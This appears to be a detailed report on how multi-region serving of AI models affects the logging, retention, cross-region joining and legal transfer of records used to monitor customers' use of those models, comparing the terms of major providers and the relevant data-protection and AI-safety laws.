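# How serving AI models from many regions changes the monitoring of their use

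## Where a request runs and what monitoring needs from it

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train large AI models and sell access to them over the internet. When a customer sends a request, a trained model computes the answer on specialised processors (GPUs) in a data centre, a step called inference. Providers group the data centres in an area into a region, which they manage as a unit. A widely used model runs in many regions at once, under the laws of several countries, and often on machines owned by a cloud company rather than the model's developer.

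After releasing a model, a developer keeps its use in check by logging what customers do, searching the traffic for abuse and, when necessary, halting the model (stopping it from answering) or rolling it back to an earlier version. Geography would not matter to these controls if one company ran everything in one building, but when serving is spread out, much depends on where along a request's path each control operates.

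### The path of a request

Suppose an insurer's program asks a model to summarise a claimant's letter. The program sends the letter over an encrypted connection to the provider's web address, where a server has to decrypt it before anyone can screen or log the text. As of November 2026, OpenAI has the network company Cloudflare do this decryption inside the chosen region for requests to its US and European addresses.

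*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, describes a service in which a gateway accepts the request, a load balancer finds healthy machines with spare capacity, and an inference engine, which holds the model's weights, computes the answer. A service with several regions must also choose a region for each request. *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft does this for its own products. A global router picks a region by network delay, distance or current load, and a second router picks an endpoint in that region, which is an address for a group of ready copies of one model.

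The engine then works in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt, which is called prefill, and then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It caches the intermediate results of prefill, so the next turn of the same conversation needs less computation if it runs on the same machine.

While a request is being served, a second model often checks the text for harm. This real-time classifier can read the prompt, the response or both. Microsoft runs its filter synchronously on its cloud, Azure, so the check is part of serving the request. The filter doesn't have to run in the same place as the model. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. Customers can run Bedrock's safety filter in a different region from the one they called, while the filter's configuration does not move.

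A request produces two kinds of records. Metadata covers everything about the request except its text, including the account, time, length and region. A content log holds the prompts and responses. The two can be stored in different places. When Bedrock routes a request worldwide, entries in the customer's usage and audit records stay in the region that the customer called, according to AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* as of November 2026. AWS stores any text it keeps for abuse detection in the destination region, where the model ran, according to its *Geographic cross-Region inference* as of June 2026.

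The gateway, balancer and engine together form the data plane, which handles requests. Before a given request arrives, the control plane decides which model version each site loads, with which settings, and where traffic goes. A halt or rollback is a control-plane change that the data plane at every site then has to carry out, which can be slow. Jaiswal and colleagues put the time to load a model onto fresh machines at about ten minutes from a store in the same region and about two hours from a remote one. A rollback is therefore quick only where a copy of the older version is stored nearby.

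### Why providers spread inference

GPUs are scarce, and the newest ones reach a few regions first. Martin and Dogar (2026), in *WANSpec*, show that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ran in only three AWS regions, while the smaller Claude Haiku ran in many more. To measure how scarcity affects waiting times, they sent very short prompts from seven regions to Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock in six regions, forty times every 15 minutes for three days. They ran the experiment in August 2025 and again in January 2026, and collected over 900,000 measurements of the time to first token.

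Nearby regions had the shortest median response times. But the 95th-percentile wait for requests from London, northern Virginia and Oregon was shortest when they went to another continent. Connection times stayed steady throughout the January run, which suggests that the delays came from queues in the busy regions rather than from the network. Martin and Dogar could not see inside Bedrock, and they tested a small model, so the result is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size for the largest models. It does explain why AWS offers worldwide routing, which *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) presents as a way to absorb unplanned bursts of traffic.

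Cost also gives providers a reason to send requests across regions. Providers mostly reserve GPUs on long commitments because renting by the hour is more expensive. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025) quotes $37.56 an hour for eight Nvidia H100s on a three-year AWS reservation and $98.32 on demand. A provider that reserves machines separately for each region has to pay for enough to cover each region's busiest hour, even though the regions peak at different times of day. In a sample of public chatbot traffic from five regions, load within single regions varied by a factor of 2.9 to 32.6, while the combined load varied by a factor of 1.29. In that analysis, provisioning for the combined peak cut the cost by 40.5%, and the paper's routing system cut it by 25%.

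None of this would pay for a web search, which takes tens of milliseconds to process when the trip between regions can take 200. A model's answer takes seconds or tens of seconds, so the trip adds little. Where it does show is in the wait for the first token, which Toniolo, Thorstenson and Dinesh (2026), in *GORGO*, write as a sum:

time to first token = network time + queueing time + prefill time for whatever the cache does not already hold

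In one test, a router in Virginia sent requests to engines in Virginia, Frankfurt and Seoul. When the router weighed all three terms, the 95th-percentile wait was 6.9% lower on one day's traffic and 15.5% lower on another's than under a rule that ties each conversation to one machine. A router of this kind will sometimes send the next turn of a conversation to another continent because the queue there is shorter.

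Electricity is another reason to run a request in one region rather than another, though the evidence so far comes from simulation. Some grids emit more than ten times as much carbon per unit of electricity as others. In *Dissecting the Carbon–SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving*, Topcu, Cim and colleagues (2026) found that a scheduler could cut emissions by up to 60% compared with sending requests to each data centre in turn, while missing its speed targets for 3% of requests on average. The savings shrank as load rose.

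Laws that bar customers from sending their data out of an area can also force a provider to add sites. In 2026 Microsoft opened an Asia-Pacific zone on Azure so that customers there could use OpenAI's models and keep the processing within the region.

Customers also spread requests across locations. Li and Du (2026), in *HACO*, propose that an AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps) should send a single step to several models in different places at once and keep the best successful result. One task then leaves records at several sites, possibly with several companies.

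### What customers can buy

Azure and Bedrock each offer three routing options, which differ in how large an area a request can be routed within. Microsoft calls them global, data zone and regional. AWS's *Regional availability by models* lists the equivalents as global, geographic and in-region. The model developers' own services offer less choice. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes one setting, inference_geo, with two values. OpenAI gives each region its own web address.

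| Service | Widest routing | Narrower options | Price of narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, June to September 2026 | Any Azure region | US, EU or Asia-Pacific zone; single region | Global is the cheapest |
| Bedrock, August to November 2026 | Any supported commercial region | US, EU, Asia-Pacific, Japan or Australia; single region | Global costs about 10% less than geographic |
| Anthropic's own service, November 2026 | "global", the default | "us" | 1.1 times the standard rate, for Claude 4.6 and later |
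| OpenAI's own service, November 2026 | No constraint | US, Europe or United Arab Emirates | 10% extra, for eligible models released from 5 March 2026 |

Anthropic and OpenAI present the price difference as a surcharge for narrower routing, while AWS presents a nearly identical difference as a discount for global routing. If global routing is 10% cheaper, the narrower route costs about 11% more. AWS's August page limits the discount to some models. Microsoft calls global deployment the most cost-effective option on Azure, but for GPT-5.6 it refers customers to a sales representative for data-zone prices. A customer with no legal constraint therefore has a standing financial reason to choose global routing, even though nobody can say in advance where a request will run.

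The options also differ in what the provider commits to. Data residency covers where customer content is stored, and inference residency covers where the model runs. OpenAI stores content in ten regions but runs models within the region in only three of them, so a customer who picks Japan or India gets storage there, but the model may run elsewhere. Anthropic lets customers choose where the model runs, within the limits of that one setting, but offers storage only in "us". Each Anthropic response includes a field that gives the geography where inference ran.

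Global routing can also bypass rules that customers wrote for an older kind of service. Many firms block cloud regions by name. But for one of the permission checks on a global request, AWS sets the region field to "unspecified" instead of the real destination, so a rule that denies Oregon by name, for example, does not match. To block the request, firms have to deny "unspecified".

### Four meanings of "region"

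The word "region" in these lists blurs where the model runs, where the data rests, who operates the machines and whose law applies. Take a Polish bank that sets up its Azure resource in Sweden and chooses the EU data zone. As of May 2026 that zone took in seven EU countries and also Norway and Switzerland, according to Microsoft, so on a busy afternoon the model may answer the bank from Switzerland, outside the EU. If Microsoft keeps the text for abuse review, it keeps it in Sweden, because the store follows the customer's resource and not the model. The operator is American, and it is not OpenAI, which trained the model and does not receive the prompts. The bank, meanwhile, answers to Polish regulators and to EU data-protection law wherever the computation took place. (Swiss law reaches the machines and US law reaches Microsoft, so the question of law can have several answers at once.)

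Microsoft's pages are inconsistent about the first of these. According to its data-privacy page, whose change log ends in October 2025, processing in the zone takes place only in EU member states.

If the same bank used Bedrock instead, any text kept for abuse detection would be stored wherever the model ran, and AWS would hold it without sharing it with the model's developer, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* set out in August 2026. Even if requests travelled the same distance in both cases, where the log is kept depends on how each company chose to build its service.

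A single request may even run in more than one place. Martin and Dogar built a research prototype that splits one request between two data centres. A small model in a lightly loaded data centre drafts the next tokens, and the large model in a busy one checks them. In their tests, this moved more than half of the drafting work out of the busy data centre. A provider that adopted the system would have parts of the same conversation in two regions at the same time.

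### Complete records, joined records, authority

Distance alone does little harm to monitoring, except when a model's weights are being copied. A log entry crosses an ocean in a fifth of a second, as a request does, and that delay is too short to matter for a review or a halt order. The harder requirements concern what each site records, who may combine those records, and who may give the site orders.

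Logs are complete only if every site that answers requests writes them and someone notices when a site stops. In the incident study by Ranganathan and colleagues, about 96% of 156 severe incidents between April and June 2025 affected a single endpoint. Customers elsewhere were usually unaffected, but this also means that a fault at one endpoint seldom shows at the others. The study's list of operational failures includes missing telemetry and late detection at endpoints with little traffic, and a provider that adds regions will tend to add such endpoints.

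Abuse can go undetected even when records are complete if nobody can compare them across sites. Someone who splits a harmful project over several sessions or accounts may leave a harmless-looking piece at each site. The systems that route traffic collect data worldwide, but not the data needed to detect this. In the design that Topcu and colleagues tested, a central component collects batch sizes, queue lengths and cache use, averaged over each data centre. These averages can be used to find an overloaded site but not a suspicious account. Joining records requires identifiers that stay the same from site to site, and permission to bring the records together. The contracts restrict moving metadata less than moving text. OpenAI exempts account data and usage statistics from its residency promise, so these may leave a region even when the prompts may not. Outside the United States, OpenAI also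 makes residency conditional on special retention terms, some of which keep prompts and responses out of its abuse-monitoring logs altogether.

Halting or rolling back a model requires a working connection to the control plane at every site and the right to use it. A developer that runs its own service has both. On Azure, Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself and states that they do not interact with any service that OpenAI operates. OpenAI would presumably have to go through Microsoft to stop one of those models, even if the machines were next to OpenAI's own.

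## What is logged, where it is kept and who may read it

### The records one request leaves

When the insurer's program sends a claimant's letter to a model and gets a summary back, the provider can keep several records of the exchange, each under different terms.

| Record | What it would hold here | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Content log | The letter and the summary | A store in the region, a store in the United States, or nowhere |
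| Classifier results | A harm category and severity for each text | Seldom specified; OpenAI's definitions appear to let them leave the region |
| Metadata | Account, time, region, length in tokens | Usually free to leave the region |
| Billing counts | Tokens charged to the insurer | Usually free to leave the region |
| Working data | Saved conversations, uploaded files, caches | Mostly the region the customer chose or the one that served the request |

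Providers' terms differ most on content logs and least on metadata and billing. For the business and education versions of ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists billing details, user logins, workspace names and logs without content among the data that may leave the region. Google Cloud does not count project names and project IDs as customer data, and warns customers not to put anything confidential in them. Anthropic applies one rate limit per customer across all the places where its models run. To enforce this limit, the company must add up the counts from every site, so some usage data must reach a common point almost as fast as customers generate it.

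OpenAI's data residency promise may not cover classifier results. The promise exempts metadata that contains no customer content, and OpenAI describes classifier results as metadata derived from customer content. A result such as "fraud, low severity" contains none of the customer's text, so it could apparently leave the region, though OpenAI does not say so explicitly.

Working data exists to make the service run, and some of it is useless to an investigator. For example, the cached results of prefill are stored on the GPU machines as encrypted numbers, and OpenAI deletes them within 24 hours. But a saved conversation contains the full text, and OpenAI's conversations endpoint keeps it until the customer deletes it, even if that customer's prompts never enter the abuse-monitoring logs.

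### Text that stays in the region

Microsoft keeps a separate abuse-monitoring store in each Azure geography where it offers a model. A geography can contain several regions. Within each store, Microsoft separates the text by customer resource, which is the customer's own installation of the service.

Microsoft said in 2025 that text reaches a human reviewer only after several automated steps. Classifiers first assign each prompt and response a harm category and a severity. Another system then scores the customer's pattern of use, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional, as with repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). A language model may check a sample of the flagged items, and the monitoring system doesn't store the text given to that model. If the automated check is unavailable or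 its confidence is too low, a Microsoft employee may review the text.

Microsoft lets that employee see only items that the system has flagged or that belong to a suspicious pattern. Reviewers look up each item by its request ID, from a secured workstation, after a team manager approves the access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the reviewers are also located there. Data-transfer law is a likely reason, since opening a file from another country can count as exporting it.

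This works well for a case within one geography. But if a customer runs half of a fraud through a resource in Sweden and the other half through one in Virginia, the text is in two stores. A reviewer can use a request ID only to find an item that has already been flagged by other means, so connecting the two halves depends on the pattern scoring. That scoring mostly needs scores and counts, which Microsoft could combine across geographies without moving the text. Microsoft does not specify whether it does.

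There is weak evidence that some monitoring data crosses borders. Ramakrishnan's *Request for Confirmation on Data Residency for Azure OpenAI PTUs* (2025) is a question on Microsoft's forum from a customer in the United Arab Emirates. According to the accepted answer, Microsoft may send metadata and truncated prompts abroad for abuse detection. The answer is anonymous and contradicts Microsoft's documentation on where monitored text is stored, so I would not rely on it for prompts. The claim about metadata is more plausible, because Microsoft's description of the regional stores is about prompts and responses.

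Customers who cannot let Microsoft store or read their text can apply for modified abuse monitoring if they qualify. Microsoft then stores no prompts or responses for review, and no employee reads them. The real-time classifiers still run, and automated systems may still review text as it passes through. If they find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can slow or suspend the account, or ask the customer to accept human review again. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review but does not say by how much. Customers can check how Microsoft has configured the service, though this does not prove what the machines do. A property called ContentLogging appears in the resource's settings with the value "false" when storage is off, and does not appear otherwise.

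Google also keeps monitored text in the customer's region. How much it keeps depends on the model and the contract, as Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* set out in November 2026. For most of its own models, Google may log a prompt if a classifier flags it as suspicious. It keeps the prompt for up to 90 days in the region or group of regions that the customer selected, and authorised employees may read it. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, rather than the standard online terms, are exempt from this logging by default.

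The rules are much stricter for models that Google calls Advanced AI, all of which come from other companies. They include every version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and of OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google logs all prompts to these models and all their responses, and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, again in the customer's region. Both Google and the model's developer run automated tools over the logs. A customer can avoid this only if the developer offers an exemption for that model and approves the customer for it.

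Further terms cover what Google calls Frontier Models, so far only one version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work. Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days, but the logs are kept in the customer's own environment, and customers with a master agreement are exempt from human review.

Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* treats logging and data location separately. Under the June 2026 text, the customer instructs Google to store prompts and outputs outside the customer's account, and lets Google aggregate them and have staff review them where necessary. The August text applies these terms regardless of the customer's earlier choices, but leaves Google's data-location obligations in force. A customer that had avoided content logging will therefore have its content logged once it enables a model covered by the addendum, but the log must still stay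 in the location the contract requires. The data-location obligations do not normally cover models and features that Google has not yet fully released, so a customer who tries a new model early may have no promise about where its data is kept.

These periods change quickly. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* listed 30 days for flagged prompts in 2025 and now lists 90. The period for Advanced AI fell from 60 days in the June addendum to 30 in the November documentation.

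Customers can also keep their own content log, but wider routing can make this option unavailable. Google's request-response logging writes chosen requests to a database table that belongs to the customer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, reports that as of May 2026 this worked for other companies' models only on single-region addresses, so customers who used those models through the global address could not turn it on. The feature is off by default, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* advises customers who want nothing retained to leave it off.

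### How choosing a region removes OpenAI's content logs

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of nearly all use of its API, the interface through which programs call its models, for up to 30 days. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires this or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

Customers can apply to have their text left out of the logs. OpenAI's modified abuse monitoring, which has the same name as Microsoft's version, excludes prompts and responses from the logs. Zero data retention (ZDR) does the same and also stops the main endpoints from saving responses for later use. In two other arrangements, OpenAI keeps some text from customers it had already approved for one of these exemptions.

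| Arrangement | Text in the monitoring logs | Human review | Regions it opens outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Up to 30 days | Yes | None |
| Modified abuse monitoring | None | No | All nine |
| ZDR | None | No | All nine |
| Private Retention | Flagged items and a sample, encrypted | Only if the law requires it | Europe |
| Safety Retention | Items that classifiers flag | Yes | Europe |

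The two rows marked "None" have one exception. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any that its classifier flags so that staff can review them. US law requires it to report such material, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains.

The last column of the table shows how the choice of region affects retention. A customer that picks the United States needs no special retention terms, so OpenAI can keep logging its text. A customer that picks any of the other nine regions must get OpenAI's approval for one of the retention controls and sign a contract amendment. In eight of those regions, only modified abuse monitoring and ZDR qualify, and both exclude the text from the logs. A Japanese company that wants its data stored in Japan therefore can't use the default terms, which include a 30-day content log, even if it doesn't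 object to the log.

In Europe, the two arrangements under which OpenAI keeps text also qualify. The customer does not always choose the arrangement, however. OpenAI reserves the right to declare a model ineligible for ZDR or modified monitoring for a particular customer, after notifying the customer in writing, and one of the two arrangements that keep text then applies. OpenAI uses Safety Retention where it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Neither arrangement qualifies in the other eight regions, so a customer in Japan under such a decision would presumably have to give up either the model or the region.

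The rule does not apply in reverse, so a customer can have ZDR without choosing a region. The contract that comes with the region keeps text out of the monitoring logs, and where the model runs has little to do with it. Since OpenAI does not promise inference in Japan, a prompt from the Japanese company may go to a data centre in another country, where OpenAI may hold it temporarily, and still leave no text in those logs. The same prompt sent without a region setting could run on the same machines and be in the logs for a month.

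OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose this setup. One possible reason is that the promise, as worded, covers content an endpoint must store to function, such as a batch of requests waiting to run, and an endpoint can function without an abuse log. To keep an abuse log in each region, OpenAI would have to build something like Azure's regional stores, with rules about who may read them. Keeping no text is simpler, and customers who ask for local storage often want less retention anyway.

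Providers can keep monitored text in the customer's region, as Azure and Google do. For the business and education versions of ChatGPT, OpenAI stores conversations, files and their backups in the chosen region, because users expect to find their old conversations again. This shows that the company can store large amounts of text in ten regions, although these chat histories are not a monitoring log and storing them in a region doesn't determine who at OpenAI may read them.

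After the text is gone, OpenAI still has the metadata and the results of checks made while it served each request. It also makes customers under modified monitoring or ZDR responsible for their users' compliance with its policies. That may work well for a company whose own staff use the model, but a company that resells access to thousands of strangers has to do much of the investigating itself, and it may have less experience of abuse than OpenAI and fewer accounts to compare. OpenAI has since begun to offer a partial remedy, Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across stored text that OpenAI's staff can't read.

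### One store in the United States

As of November 2026, Anthropic's own service offered storage only in the US, and nobody could change a workspace's storage setting after the workspace was created. A prompt processed in a European data centre can therefore still be stored in the US.

Keeping data in a single store in the United States makes investigations easier, because if Anthropic retains the text of two related requests, it does not have to search separate national stores. But some customers are unwilling or not allowed to store their data in the United States. They can go to a competitor, or buy Claude through a cloud company such as Google, whose terms put the monitoring logs in the customer's region. Anthropic's single store therefore does not give it a complete view of these customers.

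A US data store may also be empty, because Anthropic offers zero data retention (ZDR) too. The company has moved towards retention for its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that business customers had to accept 30 days of retention to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Storage costs too little to explain regional stores

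One might suppose that providers keep logs near the machines because there is too much text to move. A rough calculation shows otherwise. Suppose a provider handles 10^15 tokens a month and each token takes 4 bytes to store, which is about right for English:

10^15 tokens × 4 bytes = 4 × 10^15 bytes, or 4 petabytes

Ordinary cloud storage costs about $0.02 per gigabyte per month, so keeping those 4 petabytes (4 million gigabytes) costs about $80,000 a month.

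Google's traffic is already larger than this. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that customers' programs were sending nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's API in October 2026. Over 30 days that is about 1.4 × 10^15 tokens, or 5.5 petabytes, which would cost about $111,000 a month to store. Google's products as a whole handled 3.2 × 10^15 tokens a month in May 2026, up from 4.8 × 10^14 a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). A month of that traffic would fill 12.8 petabytes and cost $256,000 a month to store.

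| Traffic | Tokens a month | Text | Storage at $0.02 per gigabyte | Average data rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round example | 1.0 × 10^15 | 4.0 petabytes | $80,000 a month | 12 gigabits a second |
| Google's API, October 2026 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 5.5 petabytes | $111,000 a month | 17 gigabits a second |
| All Google products, May 2026 | 3.2 × 10^15 | 12.8 petabytes | $256,000 a month | 40 gigabits a second |

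These figures assume that the provider keeps everything for one month. Keeping it for 90 days or keeping three copies would each triple the cost. Images matter more, because a one-megabyte photograph might count as a thousand tokens, which is 1,000 bytes per token instead of 4 for text. If one token in a hundred came from such photographs, the provider would store about 3.5 times as much data, and storing a month of Google's API traffic would cost about $390,000. But text compresses well, and programs that resend a whole conversation at every turn produce many duplicate tokens that the provider needs to store only once.

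Even the higher storage figures are small compared with the cost of answering the requests. At the on-demand price that Xia and colleagues quoted, eight H100 GPUs cost about $71,000 a month. Storing the text of Google's API traffic for a month would cost about as much as renting a dozen of these GPUs, and a service of that size needs far more. The conclusion would hold even at ten times the storage price, when the bill would equal the rent of about 125 GPUs.

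Bandwidth does not explain regional storage either. Sending all the API text to one place would take 17 gigabits a second on average, and a single modern long-distance optical channel can carry several hundred. Even at ten cents a gigabyte, Google would pay about $550,000 a month for the transfer, which is more than the storage would cost but little for a company of that size. When a provider routes prompts abroad for inference, they cross the same networks anyway.

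Having a model reread all the text would cost far more than storing it, but the cost would be about the same with one store as with ten. The reasons for regional stores must therefore be legal and commercial. Customers ask for them, some laws restrict moving personal data, and a single store holding everyone's prompts would be a tempting target for thieves.

### What metadata alone can show

Metadata can usually be moved between regions, so it is often the only record that an investigator can compare across all of them. Ansari examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and more briefly that of AWS, as it stood in May 2026. All four recorded metadata that tied each request to an authenticated account, along with counts of input tokens, output tokens, tokens read from a cache and tokens the model used for reasoning before it answered. Most also kept some record of the region.

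Suppose an account sends 400 requests between two and five in the morning. Each has a long prompt that comes mostly from the cache and a short new part, and each gets a page of output. An investigator could work out a good deal from this:

- A program is probably sending the requests, since they arrive at a steady rate all night.
- The prompts share a long opening passage, because a cache only helps when a prompt begins with text that the service has recently processed.
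- The model did a certain amount of reasoning for each answer, which gives a rough idea of how hard the task was.
- The account belongs to a known customer, and other accounts may share its billing details.

Ansari points out that the region field records where the service admitted and routed a request, but does not prove which hardware processed it.

But the investigator would still not know what the requests were about. An insurer writing 400 letters to claimants overnight, all from one long set of instructions, could leave exactly this trace, and so could a fraud ring writing 400 letters to its victims. The counts also don't show whether the model did what it was asked, because a very short answer may be a refusal or just a "yes".

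Classifier results help if the classifier recognises the harm. A crude scam letter would probably get a high score, and 400 high scores from one account would be easy to notice. A well-written letter asking someone to confirm their bank details looks much like a real bank's letter, so it may get a low score. Adding up 400 low scores doesn't help much, because the insurer's account would have them too. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a similar problem with cyberattacks, where requests that each look like ordinary research may reveal an attack when someone reads them together. According to OpenAI, the safety checks it already used under ZDR as of August 2026 judged each interaction individually.

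Ansari's ratings support a cautious view of metadata. He rated account tracking and region tracking as already in commercial use, but then assessed each against twelve combinations of adversary role and capability. He judged the protection from each to be adequate in two combinations, partial in two and inadequate in two, and considered the other six not applicable. These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgements. A second rater checked the readiness ratings for seven of the survey's twenty mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

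Metadata is also of little use for re-examining past activity. If a provider learns in November how the fraud ring words its instructions, it can search any prompts it kept from October for that wording and find other accounts that used it, perhaps in other regions. If it kept only scores, it is limited to what its classifier detected in October. Even a full content log allows this search only until the retention period ends. With a 30-day log, a provider that learns of the fraud six weeks after the prompts were sent can no longer search them.

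## Laws that restrict moving logs and laws that require keeping them

Providers set most of these storage regions and retention periods themselves, but the law limits their choice. Data-protection and localisation laws restrict where providers may send logs, while AI-safety laws in the EU and California require developers to report serious incidents, which is hard to do without logs. Most of these laws set conditions on monitoring all regions from one place, and few forbid it. The strictest limits often come from customers' contracts.

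### Sending logs out of the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. That includes much of the metadata that contracts allow to leave a region, such as an employee's login, IP address and working hours.

A company needs a legal ground to send such data outside the European Economic Area, and Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* names two common ones. One is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The other is a set of standard contractual clauses, which the sender and recipient sign. A sender using the clauses must also check that the recipient country's laws do not undermine them.

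On either ground, the GDPR allows a US developer to copy its Frankfurt logs to Virginia for central monitoring if it also has a legitimate reason to monitor (the recitals give network security as an example), collects no more data than it needs and deletes the data afterwards. Under EU regulators' guidance, reading a Frankfurt log from California also counts as a transfer. A company can avoid this kind of transfer by employing reviewers in Europe, as Microsoft does.

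### How secure the transatlantic ground is

The current adequacy decision for the United States dates from July 2023 and covers companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. More than 3,700 had joined by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice struck down the two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, because of US surveillance practices (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025).

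Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the third, the Data Privacy Framework. He sits on the board of France's data-protection authority but sued in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). The court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. He appealed on 31 October, and the Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026, so the framework remains in force.

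The official notice of the appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), lists four grounds. Two challenge the Data Protection Review Court, a US body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance. Latombe argues that the rules for appointing and dismissing its judges leave them too dependent on the government, and that the body is not a tribunal established by law. The other two concern bulk data collection by US intelligence agencies. The General Court accepted judicial review after collection as sufficient, while Latombe wants an independent authority to approve collection beforehand. He also objects to the US president's power to secretly update the purposes for which bulk collection is permitted.

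A separate problem arose on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that companies make under the framework, and the adequacy decision relies on the FTC's independence. In the letter *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, Talus (2026), chair of the European Data Protection Board, asked the European Commission to assess the consequences. In November the US official in charge of the framework told a conference that he saw no practical impact, and his counterpart at the European Commission largely agreed. Both help run the framework, so their confidence is weak evidence of how a court would rule. Max Schrems, whose cases led to the framework's two predecessors being invalidated, was preparing another challenge.

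If the framework were annulled, the effect on a developer's logs would depend on the reason. If the problem was the FTC, the developer could switch to standard contractual clauses, which rely on other institutions for enforcement. A ruling against bulk collection would weaken the clauses too, because a sender has to consider US surveillance law before using them. Ireland's regulator already fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the US under such clauses. After such a ruling, a developer might have to review European text in Europe and replace names in the metadata with codes before sending it abroad, using the same codes at every site so that accounts still match.

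### India, China and the United Arab Emirates

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 generally allows transfers abroad but lets the government restrict them. Rules that India published in November 2025 also let the government require large companies that it designates to keep specified personal data in India, along with the traffic data about its movement. The restriction could therefore cover metadata as well as prompts. These duties start in May 2027 under the published timetable.

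Some Indian rules are already stricter. Since 2018 the Reserve Bank of India has required payment companies to store payment data only in India. They may process a payment abroad but must delete the foreign copy within a day, so prompts that contain payment data can't be kept in a 30-day log in Virginia. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, requires companies to keep 180 days of system logs in India, though its guidance accepts storage abroad if the company can produce the logs on request. For most other data, then, India allows storage abroad under certain conditions.

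China comes closest to prohibiting the export of personal information. Its Personal Information Protection Law requires operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that handle personal information above a set volume, to store it in China. They can export it only after a government security assessment. Rules from March 2024 exempt many smaller transfers, including transfers of non-sensitive information about fewer than 100,000 people in a year. Companies also need government approval before giving personal information stored in China to a foreign court or police force. In 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its models in mainland China, so these rules mainly affect other developers and multinational customers.

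The UAE's 2021 federal data-protection law, like the GDPR, allows transfers of personal data abroad under certain conditions. But the country's 2019 health-information law prohibits storing or processing health information abroad unless a ministerial exception applies. A clinic in Dubai that puts patient records into prompts may therefore need to use a model hosted in the country and keep any content log there.

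### What developers must keep and report

The explicit logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or prices health insurance. The company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. A developer that only sells access to a model is often neither the supplier nor the user of such a system. An insurer would have to keep logs for a tool it builds to price health cover, but probably not for using a model to summarise claimants' letters.

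These duties have not started. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through the digital omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
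| AI Act, logging | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems | Keep automatic logs | At least 6 months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days | August 2026 on paper |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Report serious incidents and keep the documentation for 5 years | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
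| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | January 2026 |
| India's CERT-In directions | Companies and data centres | Keep system logs for 180 days and report cyber incidents | 6 hours | 2022 |

The omnibus postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk but not Article 73 itself, so the article presumably has little to apply to before December 2027. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* points out that, once the article does apply, the supplier's reporting duty passes to the organisation using the system if the supplier cannot be reached, for example because it has not answered within 24 hours.

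The Act already requires developers of the largest models to report incidents. As Ansari notes, it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and none of the training-compute threshold regimes he surveys attaches a duty to inference. The Act's rule therefore covers developers based on the amount of training, but the incidents they must report include harm from later use.

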